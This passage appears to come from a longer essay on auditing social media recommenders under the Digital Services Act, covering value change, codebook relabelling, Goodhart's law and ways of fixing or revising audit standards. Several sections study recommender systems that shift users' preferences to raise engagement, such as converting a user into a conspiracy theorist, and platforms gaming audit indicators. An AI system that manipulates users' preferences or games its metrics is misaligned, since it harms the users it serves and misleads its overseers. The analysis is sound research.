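Auditors also have less time than the Commission. The Commission took almost two years to publish its findings on addictive design and nearly three to reach those on rabbit holes, while an auditor has to cover every obligation within a yearly cycle.

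The Commission is both investigator and judge in the TikTok case, and it has published its conclusions without the measurements behind them. TikTok disputes those conclusions, so measurements from someone else would be valuable. An auditor could provide them without deciding whether TikTok broke the law. The regulation requires an auditor who can't reach a conclusion to explain why, and the auditor could include in that explanation how much minors used the app at night, how often they opened it and what happened to their feeds after they pressed "not interested".

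## When values change, and when the feed changes them

The Digital Services Act requires a new audit every year, so auditors and readers will compare scores over time. Suppose an audit of tolerance in the town with the mosque flags 10% of posts as hostile one year and 13% the next. The feed may have got worse, but other things may have changed as well:

- Residents may care more or less about tolerance than they did.
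- The meaning of tolerance may have shifted, so that remarks people once considered harmless now count as contempt.
- The language of the posts may have changed, so that labels designed for last year's vocabulary misread this year's.
- The recommender may have changed its users' preferences, and with them the standard by which they judge it.

### How a society's values move

Gallup has polled Americans since 1958 on whether they approve of marriage between Black and white people. Approval was 4% in 1958, 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991, 87% in 2013 and 94% in 2021. An auditor in 1958 who used the majority's view as the standard would not have objected to a newspaper that treated such couples as a scandal.

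The average rise was about 1.4 percentage points a year, which would hardly show between two annual audits but would make a criterion badly out of date within a couple of decades. Researchers disagree about how typical this pace is, and *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) contrasts several of their views. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede thought cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood and mostly keep them, so a society changes as generations replace one another. Other studies have found faster shifts after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

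Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a taxonomy of value change in *Design for value change* (2018) because designers had paid little attention to how values may change once people use a technology. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), a commentary he co-wrote, describes five types of value change. The last column of the table adds what each type would mean for an audit.

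| Type of change | Their example | What an auditor would have to revise |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | The list of values |
| A known value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once turbine noise disturbed neighbours | The list of values |
| Priorities shift | Car design gives more weight to pedestrians' safety | Weights or minimums |
| The meaning shifts | Privacy, once mainly about rooms, is now mainly about data | The definition and the indicators |
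| The specification shifts | The EU bans battery cages for hens | The indicator or the pass mark |

Social media has already gone through such a change. According to Van Der Weij and colleagues, many people at first wanted platforms left largely unregulated to protect free speech. False news and polarisation then made truth and preventing harm relevant to deciding which posts to allow.

Van de Poel separates whether values have changed from whether the change is desirable, and an auditor needs to ask both questions. If contempt for the worshippers becomes normal in the town, a survey will record a change in values, but the survey alone is no reason to relax the criterion.

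A society's values can also differ from what its members privately think. Van de Poel takes an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Surveys in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso have found low support for female genital cutting although the practice is widespread, which could happen if each family believes the others expect it. A feed might produce something similar if a few prolific accounts made residents think most of their neighbours despised the worshippers. An auditor could check by asking residents both what they think and what they believe most of their neighbours think. If only the second answer changed after people joined the platform, a survey of private attitudes would miss the effect.

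### Labels that fall behind the language

Gallup's 1958 question referred to "colored people", an ordinary expression at the time. The company later changed the wording because it would have distracted or offended later respondents. Audits of feeds face this problem much sooner because people invent new terms to avoid filters.

Around 2016, antisemites on Twitter began putting triple parentheses around the names of Jews. A labeller unfamiliar with the symbol would have treated it as stray punctuation and missed the contempt. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, then added it to its database of hate symbols, and many Twitter users, Jewish and not, put the same marks around their own names in solidarity. A labeller that had just learned to flag the symbol would have wrongly flagged these users too. Both errors would have occurred even though the definition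 of contempt had not changed.

### Splitting a change in a score

An auditor can separate a change in the standard from a change in the feed by labelling old posts again. Suppose the citizens' panel decides after the first audit that telling the worshippers to be grateful they are allowed to stay counts as contempt. The auditor revises the codebook, the written rules for labelling posts. Under the old codebook, 10% of year-one posts were hostile. Under the new one, 13% of year-two posts are. When the auditor applies the new codebook to the year-one posts, the figure is 12%. The change then splits into two parts:

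13 − 10 = (12 − 10) + (13 − 12)

The posts don't change within the first bracket, so its two points come from the stricter standard. The one point in the second bracket comes from the feed, because the codebook there stays the same.

The auditor could also go the other way and apply the old codebook to the year-two posts. If those posts contain new slang, the result may differ, as in this continuation of the example:

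| Codebook | Year-one posts | Year-two posts |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 10.5% |
| Old definition with new slang added | 10% | 11% |
| New definition with new slang added | 12% | 13% |

With the old codebook, the feed seems to have become only half a point worse, because the labeller doesn't recognise some of this year's insults. Once the auditor adds the new slang to the codebook, both definitions show a rise of one point. But if the feed had begun to favour the posts that tell worshippers to be grateful, the new definition would show a larger rise than the old one, and the auditor should publish both figures.

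The two parts also differ in precision. With 10,000 independent posts a year, the one-point rise in the feed has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. The margin for the two-point effect of the standard is only about 0.3 points, because that effect compares two labels on the same posts. This assumes the new codebook adds flags without removing any. In a smaller audit, the auditor might be able to measure the effect of the standard fairly precisely but not tell whether the feed had changed.

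This method requires the auditor to keep copies of the posts, since links expire and platforms delete content. An auditor who switches to a newer labelling model has to run it on the old posts too, so that all the posts are labelled the same way. Even then, the recommender may not have caused the remaining one-point rise. If hostile posts in the same users' chronological feeds also rose by one point, people were probably posting more of them.

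### Estimating what a recommender does to preferences

The recommender can also change the preferences of the people who judge it. The company need not intend this induced preference shift. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, either because there is more content for them or because the people who hold them click more reliably. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore do better by moving users towards those preferences.

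Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted companies to estimate these shifts before deploying a system. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each item as a list of numbers *x* and a user's preferences at time *t* as a list *u*ₜ of the same length. The item's value to the user is the product *u*ₜ · *x*.
2. Assume a rule for how users choose, in which the probability of picking an item rises exponentially with its value.
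3. Train a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers the preferences that make each next choice likely.
4. Let a new recommender select items for simulated users. The network predicts each choice, adds it to the history, updates the preferences and repeats the process.

The researchers didn't try to define a bad shift. They chose two baselines they considered fairly safe and measured the distance from each. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The distance from a baseline is

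*D* = Σₜ E[ *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · *x*ₜ ]

where E means the average over possible outcomes, *x*ₜ is the item the user chose at time *t*, *u*ₜ is the user's preferences by then and *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the baseline preferences. The distance is large when users value what they chose but would not have valued it with their baseline preferences. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and the value of an item is the cosine of the angle between them. If a user moves from 130° to 80° and picks an item at 80°, its value is 1 by the new preferences and 0.64 by the old ones, so that choice adds 0.36 to the distance.

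To discourage such shifts, the researchers trained recommenders on the sum of three values: the value of the chosen items under users' current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they form when recommendations are random. They tested this on simulated users who started near 130° on a circle. The table gives totals over each simulated history. A myopic recommender considers only the next choice, while a long-horizon one maximises the total.

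| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but users' choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this 30% drop slight, but a company would probably disagree.

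These figures rely on knowing the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody knows for real people. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But a long-horizon recommender trained in simulation without the penalty had an estimated sum of 7.17 and a true sum of 3.36, so an auditor using the estimates with a pass mark of 7 would have passed it.

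The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation by making users more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender would gain by moving them there. They took the rule for how preferences change from an economic theory. The results therefore show that the method can work under its assumptions, but they don't measure how often real platforms shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The method would also penalise changes that many people would welcome, such as a resident coming to like the worshippers after watching interviews with them, because the resident would have moved away from both baselines.

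### When satisfied users are weak evidence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences a system should serve, a question that remains even if its designer knows exactly how preferences change. Engineers usually train systems on one fixed reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. The paper instead uses a separate reward function for each state of mind a person might be in, and lets the system's actions move the person between those states.

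In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who is content and scores each further one at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three rounds are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur, as long-horizon recommenders do with clicks, therefore gets a higher total by converting him.

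A shorter horizon would prevent this, because the conversion isn't worthwhile until the third round. But it would encourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but later erodes users' trust in the site. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason, according to Carroll and colleagues.

Bob's contentment is a problem for an auditor because a feed scores better the more it persuades people. Suppose that 30% of a group of residents consider posts mocking the worshippers acceptable in January, before they join a platform, and 55% do in December. If the auditor asks in December whether the feed matches their values, more of them will say yes than would have in January, even if the feed is the same.

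Not all agreement is suspect, since people choose accounts that share their values and may have held those values for decades. But in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, using X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks made users' opinions on policy and current events slightly more conservative and changed which accounts they followed.

### Whose preferences, and when

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose preferences a system should serve, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or risks being too cautious to be practical. An auditor faces much the same choice. The table continues the invented example and shows how four groups might answer the same question.

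| Who judges | Consider the posts acceptable |
|---|---|
| Residents in January, before joining | 30% |
| The same residents in December | 55% |
| The same residents after a weekend of deliberation | 35% |
| Similar residents kept off the platform at random, in December | 40% |

**Initial preferences** are unaffected by the feed, at least if the auditor records them before people join. But using them as the standard makes no allowance for learning. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system serving his initial preferences would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. In an example drawn from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system serving that ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. There may also be no record of what people thought before joining a platform they have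 used for ten years.

**Current preferences** have the advantage of belonging to the people using the feed. Overriding them can be paternalistic, especially when someone has changed their mind for good reasons. But this standard is the easiest to satisfy by persuading people, and the posts in the example pass it with a 55% majority.

**Later, considered preferences** seem better, because people often understand an experience only afterwards. But hindsight alone isn't enough, since Bob would endorse his conversion in hindsight too. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that the fact that people desire something "only raises the question of its desirability". To answer that question, people have to examine what produced the desire and what would follow from acting on it. In an audit, that might mean telling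 residents how the feed chose its posts, giving them a few weeks away from it and letting them talk to worshippers. Each of these conditions can influence the answer, so the organisers should choose them before they know the results.

**People who weren't exposed** are the best guide to what the feed did. Acceptance rose by 25 points among users and by ten points among residents who stayed off the platform, so the feed accounts for only 15 points of the rise among users. That may be an underestimate, because the two groups talk to each other. But the unexposed group has no special authority as a standard of what is right. If the local newspaper had campaigned against the mosque all year, the 40% would reflect the newspaper's influence.

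Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed the most cautious of the eight rules. It permits a system only if a person, in every state of mind they could end up in, would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone qualifies. An auditor who required all four groups to agree would often reach no verdict. The disagreement would still be worth publishing, because a feed that has majority support only among the people it has influenced differs from one that everybody accepts.

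The posts mock the worshippers, but none of the four standards in the table ensures that anyone asks them. A citizens' panel could include them, but its members use feeds too, which may have shaped their views. The organisers could ask a random half of the members to stay off the platform for a month before the panel meets. If the two halves then voted differently on how much hostility to allow, the feed would have influenced the standard used to audit it. Similar votes would give some reassurance that using the platform that month had not changed the members' views, but would not rule out an effect from earlier years.

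### Reflection while scrolling

Considered preferences are hard to collect because people rarely stop to form them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that prompts users of Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, to reflect as they watch. A user can ask to see more of something or to avoid it. If the extension can't tell whether a video matches such a request, it asks the user. If a user watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding gaming clips.

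Compass then hides videos the user wants to avoid. Users can also ask to see more of something. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match that request, Compass opens a background tab and imitates a user watching and liking such videos, so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more. If that is too slow, it inserts matching videos directly.

The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over ten days in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used the full version, while the other seven could set the same preferences on a separate page but got no prompts. In the full version, 49.3% of videos matched something the user had asked to see, compared with 20.3% in the other version. Users of the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one refinement in total. One person in that group forgot the tool existed. The two versions did not differ significantly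 in how much unwanted content got through, probably because both filtered it.

Barua and colleagues call these results suggestive, which is fair because the sample was small and recruited through personal contacts at a university. A match rate can also rise because the user's standard has changed. A user who broadens "science facts" to include history will find more matches in the same feed. Such changes are unlikely to explain most of the gap here, because feeds in the full version already matched well at the start.

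The experiment suggests that people will update what they ask for if a tool prompts them at the right moment, and that they seldom return to a settings page on their own. But the prompts start from whatever is on the screen, and participants mostly asked for topics, such as the Beatles or restaurants in New York, and seldom addressed broader matters such as the variety of their feed or how compulsively they watched. A resident whose feed had been full of jokes about the mosque for a year might likewise be asked whether to show more of them, and might sincerely say yes.

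## Fixing the values in advance or leaving them open

If a feed can change the standard by which people judge it, an auditor has a good reason to write that standard down before the audit begins. But values also change for other reasons, and a standard written today won't reflect those later changes. The auditor has to decide how much of the standard to fix in advance and who may change it later.

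### What an auditor gains by fixing the standard

Fixing the values in advance lets platforms adjust before an audit. A platform that learns in January that an auditor will count posts demanding the exclusion of Muslims from jobs or housing can change its ranking before the count begins. If the auditor reveals this only afterwards, the platform has to guess beforehand what the auditor will object to. It may demote lawful criticism of a mosque's parking plans to be safe, or change its ranking on a guess and then again after the results. A fixed standard also lets readers compare years and firms, which they can't do if one auditor counts hostile posts and another counts users who see more than ten such posts a day.

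Fixing the standard in advance also restricts the auditor. Suppose an auditor uses ten equally good, independent indicators to measure the difference in hostility between a feed and an equally hostile reference feed. By chance alone, the highest of the ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above zero and the lowest about 1.5 below. An auditor who picks one indicator after seeing the results can therefore make the platform look better or worse while reporting only accurate numbers.

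A published plan also makes outside pressure easier to notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, report that Google held up their paper while one of them worked there, because a paragraph on engagement-based ranking mentioned YouTube. They say some of the company's reviewers would have accepted the paragraph if it had named only other platforms. This is one side's account, but a paid auditor could easily face similar requests. If the auditor had published a list of services and indicators beforehand, outsiders would see what the audit had left out.

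### What a fixed standard misses

Very specific rules go out of date and can fit badly from the start. Withrow and Weissmann give the example of the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a US Senate bill from 2021. It would have made platforms offer a feed that didn't use users' data unless the users had provided it for that purpose. The bill would have covered AllTrails, a hiking trail recommendation app that needs its users' location. Users could still have supplied their location, so the objection is a little overstated, but a rule aimed at social media feeds suits a hiking app less well.

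A fixed list also leaves some harms out. Stray and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a platform that switches from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. An auditor whose list contained only clickbait would record an improvement.

The most serious drawback of fixing the values in advance is lock-in, where a standard stays in force after people have good reason to change it. An American auditor who had adopted the majority's view of interracial marriage as a permanent standard in 1958 would have locked in a prejudice. With feeds, lock-in can also be hard to detect. Suppose the first audit ranks tradition far above tolerance, and platforms promote traditional posts to pass. If a survey ten years later finds that residents also rank tradition first, the standard may have been right all along, or the promoted posts may have shifted residents'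 views toward it.

### Rules and standards in law

Legislators face a similar choice. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. In the water pollution example from *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which substances those are. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

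A rule is therefore worth its cost if people will use it often. Suppose that developing and testing a precise indicator of contempt costs €300,000, and that it saves €20,000 per audit because the auditor doesn't have to argue every case afresh. The indicator then pays for itself after 15 audits. A regulator that audits 25 platforms a year would recover the money in the first year, but a university that audits one a year would need 15 years, and the indicator would probably be obsolete by then.

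Kaplow treats the distinction between rules and standards as a matter of degree. If everyone expects a court to rely on a recent government study of hazardous substances, a standard works almost like a rule. He also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. An auditor could fix in advance either one crude limit, such as two percentage points of extra hostility, or separate limits for threats, insults and false accusations.

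Three existing approaches run from fixed to open in their choice of values:

| Approach | Fixed in advance | Left open | Who fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's state-defined values | The names of the values | Which content conforms to them | Officials |
| The Digital Services Act's risk categories | The areas of possible harm | Indicators and pass marks | Companies, auditors, the Commission and courts |
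| User-driven baselines | The test and its threshold | The values themselves | Users, through the accounts they follow |

The order changes if the approaches are ranked by how well a company can predict the verdict. A platform can run the user-driven test on its own feeds before an audit. China's list works largely as a standard in Kaplow's sense, because officials decide what conforms to it. It therefore gives companies less certainty than they might expect from its fixed wording.

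User-driven baselines change whenever users follow different accounts, so they don't need revising when values change. But Cen and colleagues accept that a harmful baseline allows an equally harmful feed.

### Why no list can be complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared contracts with the objectives that engineers give AI systems. A complete contract would state what a worker or firm receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. The table applies some of the reasons for this to an audit.

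| Why contracts have gaps | How the same gap could arise in an audit |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | A list of antisemitic symbols from 2015 omits triple parentheses |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | The auditor defines contempt for Muslims but can't afford to do the same for every other minority |
| Nobody could verify the facts | No evidence can show that a feed made one particular neighbour stop greeting a worshipper |
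| The parties expect to know more later | The auditor waits for an experiment before limiting a type of post |
| One party keeps quiet about a gap | A company knows that its notifications spread hostile posts and proposes no benchmark for them |

The last reason matters a great deal under the Digital Services Act, because auditors start from benchmarks that the companies provide.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from AI safety research to explain how people manage with incomplete contracts. A robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She knows that a court or her employer would blame her for breaking it, or that she would blame herself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to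 draw on norms from outside their written objectives.

An audit could give someone the authority to report harms that aren't on its list. If the list covers only written posts and the platform begins to recommend live audio rooms where speakers mock worshippers, that person could object without waiting for a new indicator.

This works less well for tolerance than for vases, because almost everyone agrees that workers shouldn't break vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that norms vary even in the vase case, since the boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred. In the town with the mosque, the worshippers and some of their neighbours disagree about what counts as harm. Whoever fills the gaps in the audit will often have to take a side, so they need some of the same legitimacy as whoever wrote the list.

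### Goodhart's law

Even a good indicator becomes less reliable when people use it to choose what to do. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, writing about monetary policy. The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen. The simplest requires no dishonesty. Let *V* be the true value of an item and *M* a proxy for it, with

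*M* = *V* + *N*

where *N* is noise that is independent of *V*. Assume that *V* and *N* are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²_V and σ²_N. The expected value of an item whose proxy equals *m* is then

E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = β*m*, where β = σ²_V ÷ (σ²_V + σ²_N)

The essay *how much do you believe your results* derives β by calculating the average of *V* × *M* in two ways. Since *M* = *V* + *N* and the noise is unrelated to *V*, the average is σ²_V. Since the expected value of *V* given *M* is β*M*, the average is also β times the average of *M*², or β(σ²_V + σ²_N). Setting the two equal gives β = σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_N). If the variances are equal, β is one half, so items chosen for a high proxy have on average half the value the proxy suggests. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true values, its variance is nine times as large and β is a tenth.

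Suppose a company tests a thousand versions of its ranking against an auditor's tolerance indicator. It measures each score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations of the true values. If the noise has the same variance as the true values and the best version scores 4, its expected true value is 2. The company hasn't cheated, and that version is still its best choice, but the improvement is probably half as large as the company thinks.

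Noise can also put platforms in the wrong order if the auditor measures some less precisely than others. Suppose true values and noise are both normally distributed, and true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If platform A scores 4 with noise of standard deviation 1, and platform B scores 6 with noise of standard deviation 3, their expected true values are 2 and 0.6. B ranks first, probably by luck, but A is more likely to have the higher true value.

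These errors are fairly mild when the noise follows a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that they can be much worse when the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.98 with the true value across all items and the noise is normal, their approximation implies that the proxy remains a useful guide until someone selects only about the top five items in a million. With heavy-tailed noise, selecting less than about the top 20% can be counterproductive. If the noise has a heavier tail than the true values, the proxy and the true value can become negatively correlated among the top items, so choosing items with a still higher proxy makes the selection worse.

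These results mostly assume that the noise is independent of the value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without that assumption, which recommenders may well violate. For example, if divisive posts vary more than others in how many comments they get, the posts with the most comments will tend to be divisive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that changed its user's preferences, and found that pursuing the metric could harm the true goal. They warn that tests on fixed past data can't detect this.

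### When somebody games the metric

Noise affects a score even if nobody knows the auditor is measuring it. In gaming, somebody deliberately changes the indicator without improving the value. Manheim and Garrabrant treat gaming as a separate form of Goodhart's law and connect it with Campbell's law, according to which people will try to corrupt a social indicator once decisions depend on it. They mention the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

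A platform could game a count of hostile words by promoting posts that express the same contempt in images. More volunteers and posts would make the count more precise, but wouldn't make it a better measure of tolerance.

An auditor can sometimes tell the two problems apart by drawing a new sample. A score that was good partly because of sampling noise will tend to fall, while a gamed score will stay high. The auditor can then apply an indicator that the company didn't know about. If hostility has halved on the published indicator since that indicator was announced but hasn't changed on the unpublished one, gaming is a likely explanation, although the two indicators may also measure different things.

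People who make content can game a ranking too. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, modelled two producers competing for one user's attention. In the model, the predicted chance of a click, like or share depends on the item's true value, a bias specific to that behaviour, noise, and the effort the producer puts into provoking the reaction. In equilibrium, both producers put in the same effort, so their manipulation cancels out. The ranking is no worse for the user, but the producers have wasted their effort. That result depends on the assumption that provoking reactions is equally hard for both producers. On a real platform, an account that enjoys provoking people may find it easier to attract angry comments than a local newspaper does. Gaming also doesn't cancel out when platforms face an audit with a fixed pass mark, because a rival's gaming doesn't lower a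 platform's score.

### A fixed core with a revisable part

An auditor could keep a small core fixed for many years and revise everything else. The core might contain the definition of contempt and a count of threats, while the lists of slang, the labelling model and the weights could change every year. Readers could follow the core over time, and the labels could still cover new insults.

Constitutions already fix some values and leave others open to revision. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would undermine its guarantee of human dignity, but a two-thirds majority in both chambers can change most other provisions. The Digital Services Act has a looser version of this arrangement. Its risk categories are in the law itself, which is harder to change than the Commission's guidelines on minors.

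The core may end up consisting of whatever is easiest to count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economic research on workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if the core of an audit counts threats, a platform may focus on removing threats and ignore contempt. Giving threats less weight than the precision of their measurement seems to justify could reduce this distortion, but an auditor would find that hard to explain to someone who has been threatened.

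The people who draft the core have the most influence because their choices are the hardest to undo. A company might therefore lobby to put an unfavorable indicator in the revisable part, where it can try to weaken the indicator later with less publicity.

### Expiry dates

If a standard expires after a set period, somebody has to reconsider it. Its parts can expire on different schedules. In the American polls on interracial marriage, approval rose by an average of about six percentage points every four years, so a four-year term might suit a definition of tolerance. A list of slang might need a new version every few months.

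Each renewal costs money and reopens old arguments. The bigger problem is that the parties may not agree on a replacement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the terms of an existing contract shape the bargaining over the next one. If the tolerance criterion lapses without a replacement, a platform that dislikes it only has to delay agreement. Laws with expiry dates carry the same risk. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

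If the old standard stays in force until a new one replaces it, anyone who prefers the old one benefits from delay, and the values are locked in again. The auditor could instead extend an expired standard for only one year and mark every result as provisional, so neither side would gain much by stalling.

### Undisclosed and rotating metrics

An auditor could publish the definition of tolerance but draw each year's indicators from a larger secret set. Schools similarly publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret, so pupils do best by learning the whole subject. This approach corresponds to what economists call strategic ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that parties to a contract sometimes leave out terms they could have included, to control how the other side exploits the remaining gaps.

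Keeping the choice of indicators secret makes them harder to game. If the auditor draws four indicators from a set of twelve, a platform that wants to be sure of a good score has to manipulate all twelve, and at some point it may be easier to show fewer hostile posts. But changing the indicators each year makes results harder to compare over time. With independent random draws, consecutive audits would share no indicators about 14% of the time. Exam boards solve a similar problem by repeating some questions, and an auditor could keep one or two indicators every year, though platforms may learn to game those.

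Independent researchers often keep their indicators secret without planning to, because a platform learns what they measured only when they publish. Secret indicators would be harder to justify in an audit that can lead to a fine, because a company should be able to know what the law requires. Publishing the definition of contempt and the pass mark would answer much of that objection.

Keeping the indicators secret also lets the auditor leak them to a client or change them after seeing the data. Depositing the plan with a third party prevents such changes but not leaks.

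### Registered plans with room for exploration

If the auditor registers the full plan with a public body before collecting data, nobody can choose the indicators to suit the results. Medicine has the most experience with this kind of registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register in advance. Under the Digital Services Act's audit rules, auditors must fix one part of the plan, the materiality threshold, before they carry out any checks.

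A strict plan would stop auditors from following up on unexpected findings. For example, an auditor who had registered only a test of the ban on profiled advertising to minors might have left out the unlabelled creator ads that Solarova and colleagues found on TikTok.

The auditor can randomly split the feeds in half, explore one half freely, and use the other to test whatever turns up. Halving the sample makes the margin of error about 41% wider, so an auditor with little data could instead report unexpected findings as unconfirmed and register a test of them for the following year.

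A paid auditor can still register an easy plan. A plan to "examine hostile content" would also leave nearly every choice open, so someone independent of the company has to check that the plan specifies its indicators, reference feed and pass mark.

### A fixed procedure for revising values

The last design leaves every value open to change but fixes how people may change it. The town could convene a citizens' panel every four years, with a set method for choosing members, hearing evidence and voting. Any new definition would take effect the following year, after the auditor had applied it to old posts to keep the scores comparable.

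Stray and colleagues describe a small-scale example from a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a computer model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how the service should balance efficiency and fairness. The researchers reported that the new algorithm distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. The models voted by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. This rule doesn't always settle a dispute. If the worshippers', parents' and journalists' rankings of tolerance, public health and free expression form a cycle, as in the earlier example, the three values tie.

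A more permanent example from politics is the standing citizens' council that the German-speaking Community of Belgium has had since 2019. Its members are chosen by lot and set the topics for citizens' assemblies. Parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. Neither example involved auditing a recommender. Panels also take time and money, and they may be too slow to respond to a sudden campaign against a minority.

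Whoever writes the panel's questions and chooses its experts can influence the result, and so can a platform whose feeds the members have been reading. The organisers could publish the questions early and let the worshippers and the companies each nominate some of the experts.

The voting rule also favours some values over others. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any change would protect the worshippers if opinion suddenly turned against them, but it would also protect old prejudices. If Americans' approval of interracial marriage rose steadily between the 1991 and 2013 polls, a panel that mirrored the public could have overturned the 1958 standard by simple majority in about 1992. A two-thirds rule would have kept the standard in force for roughly another ten years.
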